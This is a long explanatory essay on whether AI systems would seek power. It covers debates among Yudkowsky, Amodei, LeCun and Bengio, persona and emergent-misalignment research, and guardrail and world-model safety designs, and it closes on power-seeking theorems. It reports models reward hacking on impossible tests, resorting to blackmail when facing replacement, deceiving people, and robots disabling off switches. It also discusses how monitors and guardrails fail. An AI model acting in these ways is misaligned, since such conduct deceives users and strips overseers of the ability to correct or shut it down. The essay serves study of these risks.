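Their main example is chess. In 1989 the world champion Garry Kasparov said that a machine would never beat him. In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue offered him a pawn in a way he described as "a wonderful and extremely human move", and a year later it beat him in a match. Deep Blue had no passion for chess and found such moves by searching vast numbers of positions. The example shows that a machine can do something well without the feelings a person would need to do it, but it is not evidence that a machine would pursue a goal beyond the chessboard.

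In *Instrumental Convergence*, from the same website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they expect indifference to be deadly. They think current training methods would give a superintelligent system many strange aims, none of them best served by keeping people happy, alive and free. People would occupy resources the system could use, and they might build a second superintelligence to compete with it. Much of this argument depends on the premise that training will produce strange aims. Rejecting anthropomorphism doesn't establish that premise, because it only removes one reason for expecting familiar aims.

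### How anthropomorphism can make people too trusting

Critics of takeover fears usually blame anthropomorphism for exaggerated alarm. Yudkowsky (2006) warns that it can also produce false confidence, in a chapter drafted for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). He describes researchers who assemble an intelligent program from parts that happen to work, without understanding how the whole behaves, and who vaguely expect it to be friendly. He argues that not knowing how to build a friendly system is survivable if the builders recognize their ignorance.

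People may keep imagining machines as human-like even after being told that machines are different. The chapter cites a 1996 study in which Barrett and Keil gave people stories about "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every part of the earth. When people retold the stories or answered questions about them, they tended to give the computer human limits. Yudkowsky concludes that they pictured it as human-like even though they consciously believed otherwise. The study doesn't show whether this makes people too fearful of AI or too relaxed about it.

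*Anthropomorphic Optimism* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates the second possibility with an example from the history of biology. Before the mid-1960s, some biologists believed that predators would evolve to limit their own breeding so as not to exhaust their prey, as a sensible group of people might agree to do. When Michael Wade later created laboratory conditions that favoured group-level restraint, his beetles evolved to eat eggs and larvae instead. The biologists had looked for a solution that people would approve of, although human approval plays no part in natural selection.

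Pinker's reassurance that a truly intelligent machine would weigh its goals sensibly is open to the same suspicion, because it depends on the machine sharing a human sense of which goals matter. Yudkowsky's alternative also has a weakness. In his 2006 draft, he describes a vast space of possible minds, with all of humanity in one tiny circle, and concludes that nobody may assume an AI system will resemble a person. But developers do not pick minds at random from that space. They now build their most capable systems by training them to predict human writing, which is a specific reason to expect at least some resemblance.

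## The case that models learn human motives from human writing

Language models are trained on the writing of people, who inherited a survival instinct from their ancestors and wrote a great deal about ambition, revenge and the fear of death. To predict that writing well, a model has to learn how people with those motives behave. Some researchers therefore think that human-like motives in AI could be real enough to affect behaviour, even though, as Zador and LeCun argued, AI systems have no ancestors from which to inherit a survival instinct. If so, people who see such motives in AI aren't necessarily projecting them, and the motives could arise without the system having worked out that they serve a goal.

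### Amodei's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In January 2026 he published the essay "The Adolescence of Technology". In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) called it a must-read, though more for its remedies than its warnings.

Amodei rejects the idea that AI systems do what people train them to do and are therefore very unlikely to rebel. He points out that developers have already seen models deceive people, cheat and develop obsessions that nobody intended. He also rejects a version of the instrumental convergence argument that says training on many different tasks will inevitably give a model a general tendency to seek power.

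Amodei thinks this is a vague argument about incentives that people mistake for a proof. He says it assumes that a model pursues only one narrow goal, while Anthropic's researchers find that models "inherit a vast range of humanlike motivations" from pretraining. Post-training mostly selects among these motivations rather than creating a new goal.

Models could still go wrong in many ways. Stories about AI rebellion might shape a model's expectations about its own behaviour. A model might decide that people deserve extermination because they eat animals, or that it is in a video game it can win only by defeating everyone else. It might also have a power-hungry personality and seek power without having worked out that power is useful, much as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything the mastermind is trying to achieve. Amodei concludes that misalignment is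 a real risk, but that first principles do not show it to be inevitable or even probable.

Yudkowsky thinks this misdescribes the older argument. His organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered Amodei with a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in the blog post *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Yudkowsky explains that the paperclip machine has only one goal because this makes the example easier to follow. He argues that a superintelligence whose goals included paperclips, staples and a hundred other things would be just as dangerous. In his view, the danger depends on whether any of those goals is a world full of happy beings who care about one another, and he puts the chance of that at practically zero.

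He doesn't think training on human text makes much difference to this. Monkeys that typed letters in the patterns typical of English would be vastly more likely to produce Shakespeare than monkeys typing at random, but they would still never do it.

Yudkowsky is right that having several goals does not make a system safe. Russell's coffee robot would have the same reason to disable its off switch if it also fetched tea. But Amodei also questioned whether models choose actions by calculating which one best serves their goals, and the number of goals has no bearing on that. A model with learned habits and inhibitions might never make that calculation. The comparison with monkeys is also weaker than it looks, because letter patterns capture almost nothing of Shakespeare, while language models have learned enough about human values to discuss them in detail, though they may not act on them.

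Mowshowitz responds more directly to the point about calculation, arguing that an agent guided by virtues or rules would also have reason to gain power, because power helps with almost anything. He thinks today's models are psychologically complex because this helps them cope with their limitations, and he expects the complexity to disappear as they become more capable. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* is less pessimistic. It argues that developers don't have to build systems that pursue long-term goals so forcefully, and that if they avoid doing so, a system's motives could be quite alien without causing a catastrophe. The disagreement is partly about systems that nobody has built yet, so evidence from current models cannot settle it.

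### A model as an actor

The cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan and his colleagues proposed in 2023 thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops this idea, which it credits to Shanahan's group and several other writers. A persona is a character, with its typical motives and manner, that a language model can take on. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, for instance, a model has to represent what each wants and knows. Pretraining teaches it to do this for a huge number of people, fictional characters and machines. Post-training then selects and refines one persona, the Assistant. When a user asks a question, the model in effect continues a script in which the Assistant replies.

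On this reading, it makes sense to talk about the Assistant's goals, just as we can talk about Macbeth's ambition without implying that the actor is ambitious.

Marks and his co-authors support the theory with behaviour that developers had no obvious reason to encourage in post-training. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie.

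In another example, researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal and let the model continue. The model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Claude's training very probably never rewarded an interest in paperclips, but they are a stock example in writing about AI takeover. This shows that a model asked to play a scheming AI will draw on what people have written about scheming AIs. It does not show that the model had a secret goal, since the researchers supplied that idea.

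The Assistant is also a strange character for a model to play. *LLMs roleplay characters* criticizes most developers for deciding that the Assistant should be cheerful, truthful and never embarrassing to the company, but leaving the model to infer what sort of person acts that way.

A model that is only playing a part can still do harm, because scaffolding carries out its commands whether they came from a plan or from a sense of how the scene should go. An actor playing a poisoner is harmless only because the bottle holds water, and scaffolding provides no such safeguard. The promise to deliver goods in a blazer did no damage because the model had no body. If the model, playing the same character, had decided that the story called for emptying the company's account, and had access to the account, the money would have been gone.

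Role-play and goal pursuit lead to different predictions. A system that plans for a goal has reason to resist shutdown whenever resistance would help achieve it. A role-player might resist only when its situation resembles a story in which machines resist, and could stop if the situation changed. The role-player could therefore be less persistent but harder to predict. But an agent on a long project reads its own earlier output, so a character that emerged early might persist.

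### How narrow training changes a whole character

The role-play theory offers an explanation for a surprising discovery from 2025. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how researchers fine-tuned a well-behaved model (trained it a little further) on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. Most of this effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

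Marks and colleagues explain it by asking what sort of person would give the answers in the training data. Someone who slips security holes into another person's program is probably malicious, while someone who writes them for a class is probably a teacher. Fine-tuning makes the Assistant more like whichever character fits the answers.

Researchers have tested this explanation by looking inside models. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to character traits, and Anthropic's *Persona vectors* loosely compares these patterns to parts of the brain. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a pattern while the model runs, which they call steering. If this changes the model's behaviour, the pattern helps cause that behaviour.

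*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes an unusually direct test of this kind on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The researchers found a small group of activation patterns common to four unrelated kinds of harmful training data. Ordinary fine-tuning on such data produced a broad misalignment rate of 27.7%, but the rate was 0% when the researchers removed these patterns throughout fine-tuning. Adding the patterns to a copy of the model that had never had the harmful training produced rates of up to 45.4%.

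Fine-tuning cannot have created these patterns, because the untouched copy already responded to them. But that copy had been through post-training, so the experiment doesn't show that the patterns came from human writing. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) provides better evidence on that point. It identifies a "toxic persona" pattern in OpenAI's GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment, and Marks and colleagues note that the same pattern responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data, even on unrelated subjects, could make the model behave well again.

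*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four open-weight models. Steering single patterns in well-behaved models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Fine-tuning on relevant documents written by people did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on machine-written questions and answers based on the same documents did. The fine-tuning result doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory, in which training on text about villains makes a model act like one.

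The question-and-answer format may matter because a villainous answer in the Assistant's place reveals much more about the Assistant than a document about a villain does. That would fit the role-play theory well. But Vetter and colleagues could not rule out that something about machine-written phrasing was responsible.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning can push the Assistant towards a darker character and also make the model worse at keeping different characters distinct. If so, some of the bad behaviour would come from the model's reduced ability to play any character, rather than from the darker character's motives.

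Developers can also use these patterns to keep a model in its intended role. *Large language models can drift from helpful personas to harmful ones* describes an experiment that stopped activations from moving too far from the Assistant persona. Harmful responses fell from 83% to 41% in one model and from 65% to 33% in another, with little or no loss of ability on standard tests. This is a large improvement, but the remaining rates are still too high for the models to be considered safe.

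### Whether stories about bad AI make AI worse

Amodei's worry about science fiction concerns pretraining, which is much more expensive to experiment on than fine-tuning. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled study. They trained four versions of a fairly small model (6.9 billion weights), mostly on the same text. One version got ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with evil machines such as HAL 9000. The other two got ordinary text plus millions of machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

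The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. The misaligned action always offered something useful for many goals, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. The extra documents covered situations similar to those in one set of scenarios. A second set of scenarios tested whether any effect carried over to other situations.

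| Training text | Misaligned choices, covered situations | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that good examples help is much stronger than the evidence that bad ones harm. Adding stories about well-behaved AI had a large effect that carried over to new situations, while adding stories about misaligned AI had a small effect that did not. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the scores of 45% and 51% could come from models with no strong leaning either way. Removing AI discussion lowered the misalignment rate on both sets of questions, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI makes models somewhat more misaligned.

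Tice and colleagues then put all four models through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with extra good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the covered situations, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model with extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because seeing bad behaviour early made it easier for post-training to target. Other ways of adding the bad examples, however, caused lasting harm. Marks and colleagues cite the study as showing that both good and bad examples shape the finished assistant, which simplifies the findings.

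The study measured small models' hypothetical choices, so it cannot show how a capable agent would act over a long task. Its method is still practical for developers to try. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the good examples only in the last 10% of pretraining, and the safety tax (the performance lost by making a system safer) was at most four percentage points on average across seven tests of ability.

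### What "desperation" does inside a model

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, such as calm or desperation. They averaged the model's activations across the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions. The resulting pattern, which they called an emotion vector, also responded to situations that never named the emotion. For example, when they changed only the number of milligrams in a user's message about taking a painkiller, the emotion vectors responded to how dangerous the dose was.

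They then gave Claude programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. Claude could admit this or reward hack, which means getting a good score without doing what the task was meant to require. It reward hacked about 5% of the time when steered away from desperation and about 70% of the time when steered towards it. Calm had the opposite effect. In one task, Claude had to add up lists of numbers impossibly fast. It cheated in 30% of attempts without steering, in every attempt with moderate steering towards desperation, and in none with moderate steering away from it. Steering towards desperation also made Claude resort to blackmail more often in a test where it faced replacement.

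The researchers also followed the desperation vector through a transcript in which Claude cheated without being steered. The activation rose as Claude's attempts failed and fell after Claude found a trick that passed the tests. This suggests that the same process can happen in normal use, even though artificial steering might have some effects that never occur there.

The experiment shows that a pattern associated with the concept of desperation can cause cheating, but not that Claude felt desperate. Sofroniew and colleagues say that their result does not imply any subjective experience. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) explains why even a causal effect isn't enough to show that an emotion belongs to the system itself. A model might represent fear because a user is afraid, or because it is writing about a frightened character, and either could change the text that follows. Better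 evidence would be a state that changed with the system's own history and circumstances, and that the emotional concepts in its training text could not fully explain. The emotion vectors do not, by themselves, track any one character's feelings over time, including the Assistant's.

The causal result is still useful in practice, because an engineer who knows that repeated failure activates a pattern that leads to cheating can watch for that pattern. This may work better than reading the model's output, since the steered model often cheated without any sign of agitation in its text.

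### When the human analogy works

Thinking about a model as a person has led to at least one good prediction that would otherwise seem odd. Amodei describes an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude not to cheat in training environments that made cheating possible. Claude cheated anyway, and then became destructive in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat because this would help the company understand the environments. Marks and colleagues compare this kind of fix to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. The child learns to act, rather than to bully as they would if praised for real bullying. The analogy works because the training data contain many examples of what an action reveals about the person who does it.

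The theory works less well when behaviour depends on how the model computes its output. Models that are good at mathematics have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and a meaningless string of words can make some models comply with requests they would normally refuse. Studying human character would not predict either failure. Marks and colleagues reply that the model is still trying to portray a human-like Assistant but lacks the skill to do it properly, like an author who gets a fact wrong. That is plausible for arithmetic, but the same reply could excuse almost any failed prediction, so the theory needs to specify in advance which mistakes would count against it.

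People can also wrongly expect a model's character to be consistent. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a model separately on six kinds of bad behaviour, including risky financial advice and insecure code. Of the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned AI systems. If a person behaved harmfully but claimed to be good, that would suggest lying or self-deception, but training may have changed how a model acts without changing how it describes itself. Interviewing such a model would therefore be a poor way to find out whether it was safe.

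Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant is the only part of an AI system that has anything like goals. The underlying model may merely run the character, as a computer runs a simulation. Developers could then make the system safe by giving the Assistant good intentions, and knowledge of human psychology would help them do it. But the model may instead have goals of its own and play the Assistant because doing so serves them. In that case, a kind and well-adjusted Assistant would be little evidence of safety, and the older arguments about goals and power would apply to the model.

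## The case that limits can be engineered in

If developers could limit what a whole AI system can do, it would matter less whether the model inside has its own goals or is only playing a character. LeCun has defended this idea since at least 2019. He accepts that a badly designed machine could be dangerous, but he expects engineers to design machines properly and to stop the ones that go wrong. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and leads the International AI Safety Report, is much more worried about current systems, but he has come to think that a different kind of AI could be safe by design.

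### LeCun's five replies to Russell

When Russell described his coffee robot in 2019, Bengio asked LeCun for a response. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* contains the five responses LeCun gave.

LeCun began by saying that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, so people can turn it off then. That is true of a task with a clear end, but Russell's robot disables the switch before it delivers anything. Some tasks also have no end. Elliot Olds, who started the exchange, gave the example of a system told to make as much money as possible on the stock market.

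LeCun also said that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms. Cars without brakes would kill people, he said, but nobody builds them. Richard Mallah, another participant, replied that there are too many caveats to write them all into an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before they get it right. Another difficulty is that a fixed penalty stops working once the task is valuable enough, as the coffee calculation shows.

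If the safeguards proved inadequate, LeCun expected people to add new terms to the objective, much as education and laws shape human behaviour. He thought this would be easier with machines because engineers can modify them directly. His example was Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks. Russell saw this as proof that the company had chosen the wrong objective, and added that Facebook was built to maximise profit, so the public could not switch its software off. Bengio worried that more capable systems would be better at exploiting a flawed objective and could do more damage with it, leaving people less time to correct the flaw.

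LeCun's fourth reply was that any machine has a physical body and needs, so people can attack it. A virus is far less intelligent than a person but can still kill one. This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence makes a system invulnerable, but attackers would need to know where every copy was running.

Finally, LeCun claimed that a machine designed only to neutralise a rogue superintelligence would win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones. Bengio suggested that such a defender would have weapons and might be misaligned too. LeCun compared defenders to police with authority only over AI systems, but this doesn't show that they would keep to that role. The job is also probably not specialised, since the defender would have to recognise anything a generally capable opponent might try.

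By the end, LeCun thought that he and Russell might agree on a good deal, including that people must be able to update objectives because nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system that could threaten humanity and whose objective nobody could change. Bengio suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and that Russell would not.

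### Planning within constraints

LeCun has since proposed a design he calls "objective-driven" AI. It relies on a world model, which he explains in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). A world model predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an action the system might take. By chaining these predictions, the system can try out a plan before acting. A search procedure then looks for actions that lead to the state someone has asked for.

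Let *f*(*s*, *a*) be the state that the world model predicts after action *a* in state *s*. The planner looks for the sequence of actions that minimizes *C*, which measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal. A guardrail *g*(*s*) rises above zero when, for example, a robot's arm comes too close to someone's face. The planner may choose only plans in which every predicted state satisfies *g*(*s*) ≤ 0.

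This kind of constraint avoids the problem with fixed penalties. If a guardrail rules out disabling the switch, Russell's robot has to leave the switch alone, however valuable the coffee is. But the guardrail rules out only the actions it describes, so the robot might still lock the kitchen door so that nobody could reach the switch, unless the designers had ruled that out too.

Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) records how LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, presented the design that July. He told the journalist Nicholas Thompson that such a system could do nothing except accomplish its objective within its guardrails, which would make it "safe by construction". A language model gets its objective from the user's prompt, which LeCun considers a very weak way to specify one. He acknowledged that choosing or training the right guardrails was "not a solved problem", but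 he expected progress to pass through systems about as intelligent as a rat or a cat, which would give engineers time to work on safety.

LeCun also said that an AI system was about as likely to do something dangerous to people as the next jetliner was to blow up. Thompson objected that aviation is one of the most heavily regulated industries in the world. LeCun replied that AI systems for medicine and driving already needed careful testing and official approval, and that chatbots did not, because they posed little risk of major harm.

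The comparison with aircraft has another weakness. Early jetliners lost wings, as LeCun mentioned in 2019, and engineers made flying safe partly by studying crashes and changing the next design. That method can work for AI as long as people can recover from the failures they need to learn from.

### When the constraint or the world model is wrong

Even a planner that works perfectly guarantees only that its chosen plan will satisfy the guardrails somebody specified, in the future that the world model predicts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, distinguish incorrect predictions from unsafe choices. The system in charge of Pinker's dam might correctly predict that its plan would flood a town and go ahead because no guardrail prohibited flooding. It could also flood the town despite a guardrail against flooding, if it predicted the river's flow incorrectly.

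Searching through many plans makes prediction errors more dangerous. As a hypothetical example, suppose a planner considers 10,000 dangerous plans and the world model wrongly predicts that one in a thousand is safe. Ten dangerous plans then pass the guardrail. If they score better than the safe plans, perhaps because they skip a precaution, the planner will choose one of them. Wang and colleagues describe how optimisation tends to favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

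LeCun's preferred kind of world model may omit information that a guardrail needs to respond to some dangers. He wants the model to predict an abstract summary of the world and leave out details that nobody could predict, which makes prediction much easier. The ideal gas law similarly relates pressure to temperature without tracking each molecule. But Wang and colleagues warn that a compact representation can lose information about hazards, and that what is sufficient for completing a task may not be sufficient for completing it safely.

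Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, studied safety filters, which override a robot's action when they predict a bad outcome. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives by a simulated car, then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. With existing filters, the car hit an obstacle. One filter compared several predictors and treated disagreement as a warning, but the predictors all gave the same wrong answer.

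Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with what the robot then observes, and becomes more cautious as the gap grows. It steered the car away in time. In a test on a real robot arm, which had to tip a tomato into a bin using out-of-date camera images, it rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best older filter. However, it has no formal safety guarantee and can react only after a prediction has gone wrong. That may be enough for a car that starts to slide, but not for an action whose first effect cannot be undone.

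The robotics survey *Physical AI* (2026) finds similar limitations in other methods. Some training methods keep unsafe behaviour below a set limit on average, but this does not guarantee that any individual action is safe. Shielding, which blocks unsafe actions as they arise, can provide guarantees, but only if the shield's model of the world is valid and the shield is always on.

LeCun's design is still useful because engineers can inspect an explicit guardrail and test whether the planner stays within it, which is harder to do with a language model's learned behavior. The guarantee is more convincing for a machine with a narrow job in a well-understood setting than for a general agent that can act in ways its designers never listed.

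### Bengio's predictor without goals

In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) wants to remove an AI's goals instead of constraining them. He compares training a language model to training an actor. Pretraining teaches the model to imitate people, and later training teaches it to please them. He thinks models may pick up self-preservation from human writing, among other sources. His alternative, "Scientist AI", would be more like a psychologist, who tries to explain what people do without copying it.

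The difference starts with the data. Suppose a text quotes a job applicant telling an interviewer, "I agree with you." A language model learns that people say this in interviews. Bengio would instead record that the applicant said it, which is true even if the applicant was lying. The system would then learn to estimate how likely different explanations are, such as that the applicant agreed or that they wanted the job. People could ask it how likely a claim is to be true, and it would answer with an estimate of that probability rather than a guess at what a person would say.

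Such a system could serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio proposes that the predictor estimate how likely an agent's action is to cause harm before the agent takes it, and that the action be rejected if harm is likely. Predicting harm requires a good understanding of the world but no wish to change it. Companies already use monitors, but Bengio expects powerful agents to get past weak ones. He says a guardrail can cope with deceptive agents only if the monitor itself is not deceptive, and he fears that a monitor built from a state-of-the-art agent might be.

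Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop the idea. In January 2026 he told *Fortune* that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year, but he admitted that this view is not common among researchers who focus on catastrophic risks from AI (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*).

### Whether a useful system can lack an objective

LeCun disputed the premise of Bengio's proposal in February 2026, after Bengio spoke at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. A blog post, *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), reproduces his statement. LeCun took Bengio to mean that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, and answered that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He agreed that language models are "intrinsically unsafe", but said this was because they have no objectives and merely emulate the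 people who wrote their training text. He proposed instead that systems should have goals and be unable to do anything except fulfil them within their guardrails.

The two men mean different things by an objective. Training a predictor does involve an objective, accuracy, but it doesn't follow that the finished predictor chooses its answers to bring something about. For example, a weather model trained to reduce its errors has no preference for sunshine. The distinction could fail if developers trained a predictor on events that its own forecasts influenced, since it might then score better by making self-fulfilling forecasts.

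LeCun's objection has more force against the claim that a pure predictor would be enough. In April, Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he could have explained this part better. He had concentrated on predictors without goals, while companies and their customers want agents that carry out tasks. He now plans to build an agent out of the predictor. The agent would estimate how likely each possible action was to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and use those estimates to decide what to do.

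This brings Bengio much closer to LeCun. Both would have a system predict the consequences of its possible actions and choose one according to a safety condition and a goal that people supply. Bengio puts more weight on making the predictor represent its uncertainty accurately, and LeCun on making the planner unable to break its constraints. A designer could pursue both aims, but either design would fail if the safety condition left out something important.

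Bengio says his mathematics gives conditions under which the AI would be vanishingly unlikely to do something bad of its own accord. The guarantee does not cover people who use the system to do harm, and Bengio points out that someone could remove the guardrail or tell the AI to fend for itself. When he spoke to Wiblin, he had not yet published the mathematics, and LawZero still had to show that a system trained this way would be honest without becoming less capable. LawZero had raised about $35 million, but building a model to compete with the best would cost billions.

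### A test of guardrails that predict harm

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the general idea using existing language models to make the predictions. They gave agents digital office work and simulated household tasks. In the strictest version of the experiment, a model predicted the consequences of each proposed action, and software sent the action back for revision if the prediction looked unsafe. The rule-following scores below are out of 100, and "safe success" is the share of household tasks confirmed as completed safely.

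| Agent | Rule-following, no guardrail | Rule-following, guardrail | Safe success, no guardrail | Safe success, guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 26.0% |

The guardrail made every agent better at following rules in office work, but only Gemini improved clearly at completing household tasks safely. It also used about six times as much text processing in office work and three times as much in the household. Showing agents the predictions without blocking anything worked less well, and two of the four followed office rules less often than they had without predictions.

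Safety sometimes improved even when Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions, perhaps because any interruption made the agents reconsider. Some of the benefit may therefore have had little to do with foresight. Agents could also break rules later in a task after the researchers had checked a prediction about an individual action.

That last result points to a problem for any guardrail that judges one action at a time. Suppose it allows actions with a one in 10,000 chance of causing harm, and an agent takes 10,000 of them. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harmful result is about 63%. The guardrail would need a far stricter limit for an agent that takes many actions, or a way to judge whole plans, but Zhao and colleagues found that predictions of safety became much less reliable further into the future.

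The predictors in the experiment were ordinary language models, and in the main comparison each agent checked its actions with its own underlying model, which is close to the arrangement Bengio warns against. The experiment therefore did not test LeCun's design or Bengio's, but the results do show that adding a predictor to an agent is not enough to make it safe.

### Rules written for today's models

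Companies cannot wait for either design, so they write down how they want their present models to behave. OpenAI reorganised its version, the Model Spec, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which means that models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people want. OpenAI dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement for situations no instruction covers.

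Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

These documents differ from LeCun's guardrails. His planner could not select a plan that it predicted would break a constraint, whereas a language model follows a written rule only as well as training has taught it to. OpenAI is still exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter. Microsoft had not used its draft in training at the time of publication, so the draft is evidence only of how Microsoft wants its models to behave. The company intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. To show that a rule works, a company would have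 to measure behaviour with and without the training meant to instil it, including in situations that the training did not cover.

The Chinese company Moonshot has provided such a measurement, though for a limit on ability rather than obedience. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, which had scored 33%. The effect was probably limited because much of hacking is ordinary programming and problem-solving, which Moonshot wanted the model to be good at.

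Moonshot later published the model's weights, so it has little control over any further limits. Bengio explained in his 2025 talk that people who have a model's weights can delete the code that enforces safety conditions, or train the model a little further to undo its safety training. They could also try to teach Moonshot's model the cyberattack material that the company had left out.

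## Does having a goal lead to seeking power?

Russell's coffee robot disables its off switch because of one particular goal. Omohundro and Bostrom argued much more broadly that almost any goal would give a capable system reason to stay switched on and gather resources. Sceptics such as Zador and LeCun think this argument wrongly attributes human ambition to machines. Since 2019, several researchers have tried to settle the question by proving theorems, and philosophers have argued about what the theorems show.

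### Counting possible rewards

The best-known theorem comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), by the computer scientist Alexander Turner and his colleagues. They mention LeCun and Zador's suspicion of anthropomorphism, and then try to derive power-seeking from the layout of an agent's environment instead.

Like Russell, they use a Markov decision process. Each action takes the agent from one state to another, and each state has a reward. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. Later rewards may count for less, because the model multiplies a reward *t* steps away by γ^*t*, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. An agent with γ close to 1 is patient. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave.

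In a simple example of the argument, an agent has two actions. One leads to shutdown, and the other leads to a junction where the agent can choose among three other end states. It stays forever in whichever end state it reaches, so only that state's reward matters in the long run. Suppose we know nothing about the four rewards and draw them independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to be the best, so an optimal agent will choose shutdown one time in four and the junction three times in four.

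The theorem does not need random draws. Four different rewards, such as 9, 6, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 9 in six of these, and one of the other end states gets it in the remaining 18, so most rearrangements favour carrying on. The same is true of any four different numbers. When Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour an action, they are comparing the number of rearrangements that favour it with the number that favour the alternative.

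Their general proof works by swapping rewards between states. Suppose one part of the environment contains a copy of another part plus something extra. If some set of rewards makes the smaller part better, swapping the rewards of matching states makes the larger part better. The larger part is therefore better under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the smaller part. For a small environment similar to the one above, the original paper proved that at least half of the rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised this bound to three-quarters in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They suggested that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

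Turner and colleagues also define power. Roughly, the power of a state is the best result an agent could achieve from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because the agent is already there and cannot affect it. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each reward is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5, the average of a single draw, and the junction has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws.

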